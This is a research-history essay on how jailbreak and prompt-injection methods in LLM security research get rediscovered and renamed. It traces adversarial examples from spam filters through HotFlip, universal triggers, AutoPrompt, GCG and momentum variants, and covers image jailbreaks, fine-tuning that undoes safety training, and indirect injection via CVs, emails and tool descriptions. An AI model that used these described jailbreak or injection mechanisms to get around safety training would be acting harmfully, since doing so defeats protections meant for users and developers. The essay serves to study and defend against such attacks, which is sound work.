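# Rediscovery and relabeling in LLM security and safety research

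## What counts as rediscovery, and how it could be counted

Rediscovery means reaching a result that somebody has already published, without knowing or citing the earlier work. Relabeling means giving a new name to an idea that already has one, whether or not the earlier work is cited. Both are hard to track in research on the security and safety of large language models (LLMs), because hundreds of papers a year describe ways to make a model misbehave, and many of them coin a name for what they describe. Some of these methods are new, while others look much like methods from a few months earlier or attacks on older kinds of software. Any estimate of how many are repeats depends on what counts as the same attack.

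### Language models and the attacks on them

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. It learns from examples rather than following rules written by hand. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake on an example (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes the usual sequence for training a chatbot. The developer first trains the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast quantity of internet text, then trains it to imitate a smaller set of good answers. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly.

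Developers use the later stages of training to make the model refuse some requests, such as a request for working malware. This safety training doesn't necessarily remove the underlying ability, so an attacker can benefit from getting around it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Jailbreaking has become harder, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but users still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

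Prompt injection is an attack on applications built on language models, in which the model obeys an attacker's text as an instruction. These applications pass the model several kinds of text, such as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and sometimes a web page to summarize. The attack is "indirect" when the attacker's text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as when a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to rank it first. NIST attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

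### Six kinds of repetition

The complaint that a paper contains "nothing new" can mean at least six things, and a hypothetical attack helps distinguish them. Suppose that in March 2023 a group publishes a jailbreak called Footnote. The attacker takes a request that the model refuses when asked directly, puts it in a footnote of a long report, and asks the model to tidy up the report. The model then answers the request.

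In 2025 another group, unaware of the paper, finds the same trick and publishes it as new. This is uncited rediscovery, and it always involves an error, because the claim of novelty is false. The group is at fault if a ten-minute search would have turned up Footnote, but it is hard to blame them if the original appeared in another field's journal, in a vocabulary they had no reason to know. Knowing about the earlier paper and leaving it out is worse, but a reader usually cannot tell from the published text whether the authors knew.

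If the other group had posted its paper nine days after the original, with its experiments finished over the winter, the case would instead count as simultaneous discovery, which sociologists call a "multiple". This involves no error or fault, but a later version of the second paper ought to mention the first.

Researchers can relabel a method knowingly, as when a group cites Footnote, uses it unchanged, and calls it Subtextual Elicitation throughout. Nothing in the paper is false, but a reader who searches for one name will miss papers that use the other. A new name is sometimes justified because the old one is misleading or already refers to something else. Uncited rediscovery nearly always involves relabeling too, because people cannot use a name they have never heard.

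A variant is a known method with a change that leaves its mechanism intact. For example, an attack might place the request in an endnote instead of a footnote and succeed slightly more often. This is a legitimate small result, but presenting it as a new class of attack is an error.

Recombination joins known techniques. For example, an attacker might put the request in a footnote and also translate it into Latin, when translation is already a familiar technique. The combination may achieve something that neither technique does alone, but only a comparison with each technique used separately can show that. A paper that omits this comparison lacks the evidence for its contribution.

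In the last case, a group tries Footnote, an existing method, on a model that reads photographs of pages. Nobody knew whether it would work in this new setting, so the result is informative, and publishing it under the old name with the old citation is fine. Prompt injection itself could count as an example, if one takes its similarity to SQL injection seriously enough.

### Three tests of sameness

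The Footnote example assumes that everyone can recognize the attack when it reappears. With real attacks, recognizing it is the difficult part, and people apply three tests, often without saying which one they are using.

Two attacks may have the same name, use the same mechanism or exploit the same vulnerability. The mechanism is what the attacker does to the input and how that produces the result. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a system's design, implementation, data handling or operating environment.

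Two hypothetical papers each present a jailbreak called Masquerade. One translates the request into a language with few speakers, and the other replaces the request's letters with symbols. There is one attack if we count by name and two if we count by mechanism. There is only one if we count by vulnerability, because both depend on what NIST calls mismatched generalization, in which the input looks unlike anything in the model's safety training, but the model's general training was broad enough for it to understand the request.

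Whether the two Masquerade attacks count as one or two depends on the purpose of the count. An engineer who writes a filter for odd symbols stops only one of them, and so should count two. A developer who extends safety training to every form of writing the model can read would hope to stop both, and can count them as one. The test by name has little to recommend it except speed, but that is a considerable advantage, since a computer can run it over a thousand papers in a second.

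The same disagreement turns up in practice. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks described in 932 papers in two ways. One of those attacks is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 method that uses a model's gradients to search for text that defeats refusals. One scheme places GCG among techniques for generating attacks, because of how it searches. The other sorts attacks by the defense they get past, and places GCG with obfuscation because of the strings it produces. The paper also counts "GCG" and "adversarial suffix", the name for those strings, as separate entries to avoid double counting. These decisions are sensible, but another team could sensibly make different ones and count a different number of attacks.

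It also matters how narrow the categories are. Two experts working for Iyer and colleagues separately classified 115 attacks. They agreed on 70.4% of them when choosing among 507 narrow categories, and on 86.1% when their choices were compared using 24 broad ones. In 29 of the 34 disagreements at the narrow level, one expert accepted the category that the software had proposed, and the other wanted a more specific one in the same branch. Many arguments about whether an attack is "really new" are probably similar, in that the two sides may see the same facts but disagree about how different an attack must be to count as new.

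### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have had words for this problem for about a century. A "jingle" fallacy is using one name for two things, and a "jangle" fallacy is using two names for one thing. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the first term to a 1904 book by Edward Thorndike and the second to a 1927 book by Truman Kelley, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives a modern example of a jangle, "grit" and "conscientiousness". For a jingle, it describes two questionnaires presented as measures of "orderliness", one with the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything". The psychologist J. Block complained in 1995 that jangles create "useless redundancies, sometimes because of the absence of historical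 knowledge", which is also a fair description of rediscovery (the passage is reprinted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, 2020).

Relabeling and uncited rediscovery give the same attack on language models more than one name (a jangle), so counting names overstates the number of attacks. Two different attacks can also share a name (a jingle), which makes the count too low. The invented Masquerade papers are a jingle when judged by mechanism, because they use one name for attacks that work differently.

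The term "prompt injection" has different meanings in different schemes. NIST calls it direct prompt injection when a user enters text that overrides the developer's instructions. Iyer and colleagues keep the term for instructions that arrive through outside data, and list a user's hijacking of instructions under jailbreaking. A figure for how common prompt injection is under one scheme is therefore of little use for judging how common it is under the other.

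The word "safety" causes similar confusion. Lin and colleagues reserve "AI safety" for unintended harm and "AI security" for deliberate attacks, but they point out that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted malicious use as a safety matter. By their definitions, research on jailbreaks is security research, even though jailbreaks defeat safety training. They also note that the two research communities developed separately, which could easily lead to one idea having two names.

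In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) used a language model to search for jingles and jangles among 459 personality scales. The model turned the wording of each scale and each label into a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. They found 340 candidate jingles (similar labels, different contents) and 164 candidate jangles (different labels, similar contents). They treated the most similar hundredth of pairs as identical and the least similar four fifths as distinct, reasoning that personality has somewhere between 5 and 100 separate traits. They acknowledge that other cutoffs give other totals.

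They also found that reducing one fallacy tends to increase the other. When they regrouped the scales under 150 labels, 136 jingles and 18 jangles remained. With only 68 labels, the jangles fell to 13, but the jingles rose to 215. Anyone who catalogs attacks faces the same tradeoff, because merging names freely puts different methods in one entry, while merging them cautiously leaves one method under several names.

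In *Beyond redundancy*, Hartman (2026) argues that organizational psychologists worry about jangles (different names for the same concept) and neglect jingles (the same name for different concepts), and so mistake distinct concepts for redundant ones. People who look for repetition among attacks run the same risk because they set out to find jangles. Hartman adds that similarity between texts can suggest that two concepts are the same but cannot prove it.

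Behavioral evidence can also help show whether two names refer to the same thing. *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) recommends comparing how two measures correlate with outside criteria. If two differently named scales are distinct, they should correlate differently with some criteria, and failing to find such a difference is some evidence of a jangle, meaning two names for one construct. The equivalent for two attacks would be to run both against the same models and see whether they succeed and fail together.

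### What a rate would need

The rate of repetition is the number of repeats found divided by the number of items that could have been repeats. Counting the repeats requires choosing which of the six kinds to include and which test of sameness to apply. Counting every variant and every transfer to a new setting will give a much larger number than counting only uncited rediscoveries, and many of the repeats in the larger count may be blameless.

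The rate of rediscovery depends heavily on the denominator, which can be papers, claims of novelty or distinct attacks. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, cross-checks flagged 76 doubtful entries, and manual review identified five of them as unattributed rediscoveries. Those five are 6.6% of the flagged entries, 0.6% of the 863 papers in which their software found attacks, and 0.2% of the 2,521 distinct attacks that remained after they merged names. The 6,366 mentions of attacks would be a poor denominator, because a paper that tests a known attack and cites its source is not rediscovering it. Claims of novelty are the natural denominator for uncited rediscovery, since only a paper that claims to be first can be wrong about it.

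None of these percentages measures how common rediscovery is. The software marked an attack as new when the paper presented it as its own contribution, and Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that a false claim in a single paper cannot be detected unless another source contradicts it. The papers they collected also date from 2023 onwards, so a group that unknowingly repeated an idea from 2014 would probably pass as original unless another paper in the collection credited the right source.

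Every other kind of evidence has blind spots of its own.

| Kind of evidence | Repetition it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| History of a single idea | Rediscovery and relabeling across decades and fields | How typical the case is, since historians choose ideas that recurred |
| Count over many papers | Multiple names for one attack; rival claims to have invented it | Earlier work outside the collection |
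| Experiment on several attacks | A shared mechanism or vulnerability behind different names | Whether the later authors knew the earlier work |
| Citation study | Neglect of older literature | Whether the neglected papers contained the same idea |
| Research on priority and competition | Simultaneous discovery, and the pressures behind it | Repeats that nobody ever noticed |

The results cannot simply be added together, because doing so could count the same paper more than once. The 2025 rediscovery of Footnote, for example, could appear in a history, a count, an experiment and a citation study.

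## Case histories: where jailbreaks and prompt injection came from

The dates and reference lists of research papers can show what each group added to an idea, what it took from earlier work and whom it credited. Jailbreaks found by automatic search descend from attacks on spam filters, through a series of papers that mostly cite their predecessors. The history of prompt injection is more complicated, because there are rival claims to its discovery and it strongly resembles much older attacks on databases.

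### Spam filters and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early contributors, the first ones in the research literature were spam emails. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues published a paper on evading spam filters, and Lowd and Meek followed in 2005. They studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word and block the message if the total is too high. A spammer could get past such a filter by misspelling a few words that counted against the message or adding words common in legitimate mail, and the message stayed readable. Biggio and Roli also mention earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints fooled fingerprint readers, so the 2004 start date depends on whether those count as adversarial examples.

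Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks and defenses against them, soon had its own meetings, including a 2007 workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues had already sorted the attacks into those that tamper with a model's training data and those that alter the inputs to a trained model.

At the time, some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, would be harder to fool. Šrndić and Laskov tested this in 2013 on a detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. But they had designed the attack with linear classifiers in mind, as Biggio and Roli point out. Later that year, Šrndić and Laskov co-authored a paper presenting an attack that defeated nonlinear classifiers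 too.

That paper was *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues published in 2013 and posted as a free preprint in 2017. In their setup, a classifier gives each input x a score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and looks for the x with the lowest g(x) within a fixed distance of x₀. To find it, the attacker computes the gradient of g, which points in the direction that raises the score fastest, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

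Biggio and colleagues tried this on PDF files, allowing the attacker to add keywords to a file but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker could not inspect the classifier and had to train a substitute on 100 files. Neural networks at first seemed more robust, because their scores were so flat in places that the gradient gave no direction. The attack started making progress again once the researchers added a term that moved each file towards the features of legitimate ones.

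They cited the spam papers and explained that earlier attacks worked only on linear classifiers and a few related kinds. They also credited the technique that inspired their use of gradients. Their paper shares a goal with the spam research, but its method was new for this purpose, so it isn't a repetition.

In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were trying to understand how image-recognition networks represent pictures. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong category. They succeeded with every picture they tried, using changes that people could hardly see, and made one well-known network classify a series of pictures as ostriches. Networks trained on entirely different data also misclassified some of the altered pictures,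 although much less often.

Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and looked for the strongest error, while Szegedy and colleagues fixed the error and looked for the smallest change. Biggio and Roli call this a "parallel discovery" that began from different premises, and simultaneous discovery seems the right classification. That classification doesn't fit the spam papers, which were eight or nine years old by then. None of the 13 works that Szegedy and colleagues cite comes from security research. If sameness means exploiting the same vulnerability, they had rediscovered something without citing it. But nobody working on spam had shown that invisible changes could defeat the best image-recognition networks, and this was the result that caused such surprise.

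Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field to 2014, when the image paper appeared at a conference. They argue that researchers working on deep (many-layered) neural networks spent the following years "re-discovering well-known phenomena". One of their examples is attacking a substitute model when the attacker can't access the real one, which the 2013 paper on PDF files had already done. Another is a family of attacks that take repeated gradient steps and pull the input back whenever it moves too far from the original. Both are specific techniques with a published precedent, which makes them better examples of uncited rediscovery than the 2013 image paper.

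They also describe changes in vocabulary. The newer literature uses "adversarial examples" for what security researchers called "evasion". Some kinds of tampering with training data, which they class as "poisoning", reappeared as "backdoor" and "trojaning" attacks. In older papers, a "targeted" attack is one aimed at particular inputs or users, but some newer papers use the word for an attack meant to produce a particular wrong answer.

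Biggio and Roli have a stake in this argument, since they wrote several of the papers they say others overlooked. But their dates are easy to check, and the image paper's reference list supports them. They also partly excuse the people they criticize, noting that more than 150 papers on the subject had appeared as preprints within two years.

### From swapped letters to GCG

Gradients were harder to use against text models than image models because an attacker can darken a pixel slightly but can only replace a letter with a different one. The solution was to use the gradient to estimate which replacement would help the attack most.

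A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Let L be a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker replaces token a with token b, L changes by roughly

(e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of L at that position. A single gradient calculation gives an estimate for every possible replacement. The estimates are crude, so the program takes a few of the most promising ones, runs the model on each to see what really happens, and keeps the best. It then starts again from the new text.

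In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this idea to fool a program that sorted news stories by topic. In one example, changing only the last letter of "mood" moved a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. By changing an average of about 4% of the characters, they could make the program give a wrong topic a probability above 50%.

HotFlip cites both the 2004 and the 2005 spam papers, which is not so surprising given that Daniel Lowd co-wrote both HotFlip and the 2005 paper. It also remarks that adversarial examples have a long history in machine learning. It does not cite the 2013 paper on PDF files, in which Biggio and colleagues consider inputs that can change only in whole steps and suggest choosing the permitted change that best lines up with the gradient. HotFlip follows much the same rule for letters, so on this point it looks like an uncited rediscovery,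 although the earlier passage is a single paragraph and doesn't discuss text. HotFlip added a detailed method for text and showed that it worked.

HotFlip has to find new changes for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a short string that would work on any text. They ran a HotFlip-style search over batches of examples, averaging the gradient across each batch. One result was the meaningless string "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to the start of positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

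Wallace and colleagues combined two known ideas and credited both. The search method came from HotFlip, and the goal came from a 2017 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had found single patterns of noise that fool an image classifier on most pictures. Wallace and colleagues also cited "parallel work" by Behjati and colleagues, who had found universal attacks on text classifiers in the same year. Behjati's co-authors included Moosavi-Dezfooli, who was therefore helping to adapt the earlier image attack to text.

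Wallace and colleagues also found a string that made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce racist text whatever the user wrote next. They found it using the smallest version of the model, and it also worked on a larger one. This is close to a jailbreak, but GPT-2 had no safety training to bypass.

A year later, two of the authors helped adapt the method to a harmless purpose, testing what language models know. People usually tested this with handwritten fill-in-the-blank questions, and a badly worded question could make a model look ignorant. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for the wording automatically, using what its authors describe as a variant of the search for universal triggers, but it raises the probability of the right answer instead of a wrong one. On a test of factual knowledge, the prompts it found put the right answer first 43.3% of the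 time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. Of the six kinds of repetition, this was a known method applied in a new setting, with the earlier work credited.

GCG took the search back to attacking. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for a string that, when added to the end of a harmful request, would make a chatbot answer it. They combined three elements:

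- **The goal.** The search tries to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, since a model that has started to agree tends to carry on. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already used this trick.
- **The search.** AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and tests replacements there. GCG tests replacements at many positions before choosing one.
- **The range.** GCG looks for one string that works on several requests and several models, and such strings often work on other models as well.

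Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the three elements of their method had existed "in very similar forms" and call their search "a simple extension" of AutoPrompt. Yet they also introduce the method as "a new class of adversarial attacks". Both descriptions are defensible, but each alone gives a very different idea of the paper's novelty. The search was a variant of AutoPrompt, but reliable automatic jailbreaks of chatbots were new.

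They also compared GCG with other search methods, as a paper of this kind needs to do. In a test that required an open model called Vicuna to produce an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time, and two other methods never succeeded. The change in how the search picks positions sounds trivial, and anyone judging novelty from a description of the mechanism would probably have dismissed it.

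The history then started to repeat itself among GCG's descendants. Momentum is an old technique for making a gradient search steadier, in which each step also takes account of earlier steps. Researchers who attacked image classifiers had already borrowed it. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, added it to GCG, credited the image attacks, and remarked that nobody had yet tried it in this setting. Their method replaces the current gradient g_t with a running average:

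g ← μg + (1 − μ)g_t

When μ is zero, the new method is ordinary GCG, so it is a variant of GCG in the strictest sense, as well as a transfer from images to text.

When Zhang and Wei searched for a separate string for each request, success against Vicuna rose only from 75.0% to about 76%. Average success rose more, from 38.1% to 48.6%, when they searched for one string to cover many requests. But they ran the experiment only five times, and the momentum attack's results had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is larger than the improvement. They also stopped each search after 20 steps, while GCG normally takes 500, so the comparison mostly concerns speed.

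Other groups changed different parts of GCG. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) lists a version with a slightly different measure of success, one that uses a smaller model to screen the candidates, and several that use GCG for prompt injection instead of jailbreaking. Its own method guides the search with the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token influences the others. An earlier variant, Attn-GCG, also used attention. The paper calls the similarities "superficial" because Attn-GCG adds attention to the usual measure of success, while the newer method uses it to give the search a better starting point. The newer method could count as a new attack or as another variant of GCG.

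Surveys tend to shorten this history. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of gradient-based jailbreaks with AutoPrompt and describes the attacks as applying AutoPrompt's use of gradients "in reverse". But AutoPrompt was itself adapted from an earlier attack for a benign purpose. The survey would not mislead readers about who invented GCG, but a newcomer who relied on it would have no reason to look at the attacks of 2017 and 2019.

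When researchers lose track of earlier work, they can set out to fill a gap that has already been filled, as happened with natural-sounding triggers. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues suggested looking for grammatical triggers, since nonsense strings are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported triggers that worked and also seemed natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) set out to find natural triggers for the same broad task, and its introduction describes past triggers as ungrammatical, with "zoning tapping fiennes" as the example. The 2020 and 2026 papers might still use quite different methods, in which case the later one could be a useful addition.

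### Simultaneous discovery in 2023

GCG was one of three papers in the summer of 2023 that used adversarial examples to jailbreak chatbots. In June, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) released the first, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, which attacked chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. They adjusted a picture until it made the model likely to produce any of 66 hateful sentences. When they showed the model this picture along with a harmful request, it often complied, even if the request was unrelated to those sentences. The method worked on three models.

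Qi and colleagues used a standard technique from research on image classifiers, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the picture within fixed limits. Biggio and Roli list this family of attacks among the rediscoveries of the previous decade. The target was new, and Qi and colleagues say so, describing their paper as a link between a long-studied weakness of neural networks and the newer effort to make language models behave as their developers intend.

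Qi and colleagues later added a note saying that concurrent papers by Carlini and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues had appeared shortly after the first version of their own. According to the note, the three papers had different motives. Qi's group wanted to show the risk of letting language models take images as input, Carlini's group wanted to show that safety training does not hold up against adversarial examples, and Zou's group wanted attack text that would work on many requests and many models.

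The first two papers are a case of simultaneous discovery, because both showed in June that altered images can jailbreak a chatbot. The third is less independent than the word "concurrent" suggests. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both the second and the third, and Zou and colleagues cite the second as an earlier source for the trick of making the model start by agreeing. They also cite its finding that existing automatic searches could not reliably jailbreak a chatbot through text alone. GCG was partly a response to that problem.

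The failure also explains why the image attacks came first. An attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount, and so can follow the gradient directly. Qi and colleagues also tried a text version of their attack, using AutoPrompt's search, and found that it needed about 12 times as much computation. They estimated that an image taking up as much of the model's input as 32 tokens of text has vastly more possible versions than the text does.

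Something similar happened that fall with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In early October 2023, separate groups led by Xianjun Yang and Xiangyu Qi reported within days of each other that a little fine-tuning could undo much of a model's safety training. Qi's group also reported that fine-tuning on harmless examples could do this by accident. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported a related result at the end of the month, and Qiusi Zhan and colleagues followed in November. The models and methods differ across these papers, but the central finding is the same.

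In both cases, the necessary tools had just become available. Open chatbots that accept images appeared in the spring of 2023. Meta released Llama 2, an open model with safety training, in July, and OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune its GPT-3.5 chatbot in August. Anyone with some knowledge of adversarial examples could then try the obvious experiment, and several groups did. A second paper that appears a few days after the first is useful because it shows that other researchers get the same result.

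### The naming of prompt injection

The early history of prompt injection lies largely outside academic papers. By its own account, the company Preamble discovered in the spring of 2022 that a user could make GPT-3 ignore its instructions. It reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May, calling it "command injection". In September, Riley Goodside, who was known for experiments with GPT-3, posted examples of the attack on Twitter. The software developer Simon Willison then named it "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection.

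Preamble therefore has a claim to the discovery, Goodside to the first widely noticed demonstration, and Willison to the name. Preamble and Goodside's findings, about four months apart, are better described as simultaneous discovery than as uncited rediscovery, because Goodside could not have cited a private report. The episode also shows that publication dates can't always settle priority, since security researchers often report a flaw to the company concerned and keep quiet until it has had time to respond.

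Academic work followed before the end of 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro studied how to make GPT-3 abandon its task or reveal its instructions. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described "indirect prompt injection", where the instructions arrive in outside material. This could be called a variant because the mechanism is the same, but there is good reason to name it separately, since the victim is now the user instead of the developer and the attacker never has to touch the application. The name they chose also keeps the connection to the original clear.

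More names appeared once companies started to build agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email. The US government's AI Safety Institute described "agent hijacking" as a type of indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft uses the term "cross-prompt injection". Both are relabeling. "Tool poisoning" is a variant in which the instructions are hidden in the description of a tool that the agent can use.

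A team at the browser company Brave examined browsers that act on a user's behalf and noticed how alike such attacks are. In each case, the browser failed to separate the user's instructions from untrusted text on a web page. CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency response team, quotes this observation approvingly in *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025) and mentions a catalog of hostile prompts that distinguishes 38 methods in four categories.

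Attacks that reveal an application's hidden instructions also have several names. Xia and colleagues found papers on prompt "leakage", "extraction" and "stealing", and decided to treat all three as one thing. This removes a jangle but creates a jingle, because the combined category covers two mechanisms. In some attacks, the attacker gets the model to repeat its instructions word for word. In others, the attacker studies the model's answers and writes new instructions that produce similar answers, without seeing the original instructions. Xia and colleagues put these in separate subcategories, but anyone who uses only the main heading will count them as one mechanism.

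### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Willison's analogy to SQL injection has a serious argument behind it. Programs often build database commands by inserting text that a user has typed. Suppose a user searches for Fred's Pizza. SQL, the language of these commands, uses an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text, so the database may treat the rest of the name as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by typing an apostrophe followed by their own command.

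CERT.at describes prompt injection as the latest example of a problem that computer security has had for about fifty years, in which a system treats data as instructions. For instance, the American telephone network once used a 2,600-hertz tone as a control signal on the same line that carried conversations, so a caller with a suitable whistle could produce the tone and take control of the line. In a buffer overflow, a program stores more data than it has room for, and the computer runs the excess as code.

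Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make the comparison more formally in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matching a list of ten security risks of language models to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software flaws. They connect prompt injection to the entries for SQL injection and several other kinds of injection, and argue that these attacks share an underlying mechanism. They also connect it to a separate entry, number 1427, which describes the flaw specifically in systems built on language models.

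Prompt injection has been classified under the heading "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks". The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept its usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save certain output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine whose authority applied to the write.

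An agent that reads a malicious email is in much the same position. It has permission to send messages from the user's account, and the sender of the email does not, but the agent may follow the sender's instructions anyway. CERT.at gives a human example: a chief executive forwarded a suspicious email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary carried out the instructions in it.

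The two comparisons lead to different defenses. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never looks for commands in the text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection, because nothing inside a language model reliably separates instructions from data. The agency suggested thinking of the model as a deputy that can always be confused, and limiting the damage it can do.

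CERT.at compares prompt injection to SQL injection but largely agrees about the facts. It knows of no equivalent of a prepared statement for language models. Filters are unlikely to help much either, because almost any English sentence could be an instruction. CERT.at recommends giving an agent narrow permissions and enforcing them with ordinary software outside the model, which is also how one would deal with a confused deputy.

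Prompt injection is best classified as a known weakness in a new setting, and Willison openly credited SQL injection when he named it. The two attacks share a general vulnerability but work through different mechanisms, since a database looks for particular symbols and a language model responds to meaning. The British argument is a useful caution against eliminating new names, because using an old name for a new attack suggests that the old remedy will work, and the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection.

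### Why these cases cannot give a rate

HotFlip, universal triggers, AutoPrompt, GCG and the momentum attack all credit their main predecessors, but this supports few conclusions, because one finds such a series by starting with a famous paper and following its references backwards, which only turns up work that somebody cited. Those references do not lead to the passage on discrete inputs in the 2013 paper on PDF files. Other predecessors may also have been forgotten, and there are certainly many papers that nobody has tried to trace.

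These papers also came from people unusually well placed to know the earlier work. Lowd had helped write one of the original spam papers, and two of the researchers behind the universal triggers paper later worked on AutoPrompt. The clearest failure to cite was between computer vision and security researchers, who published in different places and were interested in different questions. This fits the idea that rediscovery happens mainly between fields, but a handful of examples is far too few to test it.

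Histories of rediscovery have the opposite bias. Biggio and Roli list techniques that others reinvented, and had no reason to list the papers that cited everything correctly. Fame also affects which repetitions are noticed. Many people have examined GCG's origins because it became a standard method, but when one obscure jailbreak duplicates another, nobody who reads either may know both. To estimate how often repetition happens, one would have to choose papers without first knowing whether they repeat anything.

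## Case histories: renaming in interpretability and alignment research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Like the study of adversarial examples, the field was divided between groups that published in different places, but in interpretability, people on both sides have argued publicly about the divide.

In 2023 the computer scientist Stephen Casper accused interpretability researchers in the AI safety community of "reinventing, renaming, and repeating" outside work. Casper described them as a small group, linked by personal relationships and an online forum, that concentrated on a few methods. A survey Casper co-wrote divided the field's methods into 21 subsections, and the group had produced a significant part of the work in only four. Casper had also often heard its members advise newcomers to start projects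 right away instead of spending much time reading.

### Entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition

Casper's main example concerns the many neurons that seem to respond to several different things. A network would be easy to understand if each neuron's activation, the number it outputs, were high for only one recognizable thing, such as a wheel.

The oldest term on Casper's list is "distributed coding", which Thorpe used in 1989. In distributed coding, a pattern across many units stands for a concept, so a group of units can represent more concepts than it has members. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Smolensky (1986) with the earlier point that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons.

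In 2012 Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entanglement", in which a network mixes the separate factors behind its data across its neurons. For pictures of chairs, the factors might be shape, color and angle. A disentangled representation keeps them apart, and many later papers studied how to train networks to produce one.

In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied the embeddings of ambiguous words. A word like "tie" has a single embedding, however many meanings it has. They found that this embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings that the separate meanings would have had:

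e(tie) ≈ a₁e(clothing) + a₂e(drawn game) + a₃e(fastening)

They called the words "polysemous" and described the meanings as being in "superposition".

Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2017 that some neurons in image-recognition networks detect several unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, called such neurons "polysemantic". It used "superposition" for the supposed cause, in which the network spreads one feature (a property it detects) across many neurons that also detect other things.

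A network with two neurons is enough to show how these terms differ. Suppose x measures how much a picture looks like a car, y measures how much it looks like a cat, and the two activations are

h₁ = (x + y)/√2 and h₂ = (x − y)/√2

Both neurons respond to cars and to cats, so they are polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But the representation has enough dimensions for both features, because (h₁ + h₂)/√2 recovers x exactly and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 recovers y.

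Superposition begins when a network that already represents cats and cars with two neurons must also represent dogs. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the network might space the three directions 120 degrees apart. A car signal of strength 1 then also adds −½ to the readings for cats and dogs. This interference is tolerable if cats, cars and dogs rarely appear together. With thousands of neurons, far more directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, and the interference between any two of them can be small.

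Polysemanticity is therefore an observation, and superposition is one explanation of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction and gives other explanations of polysemanticity, including the one in the example with only cars and cats.

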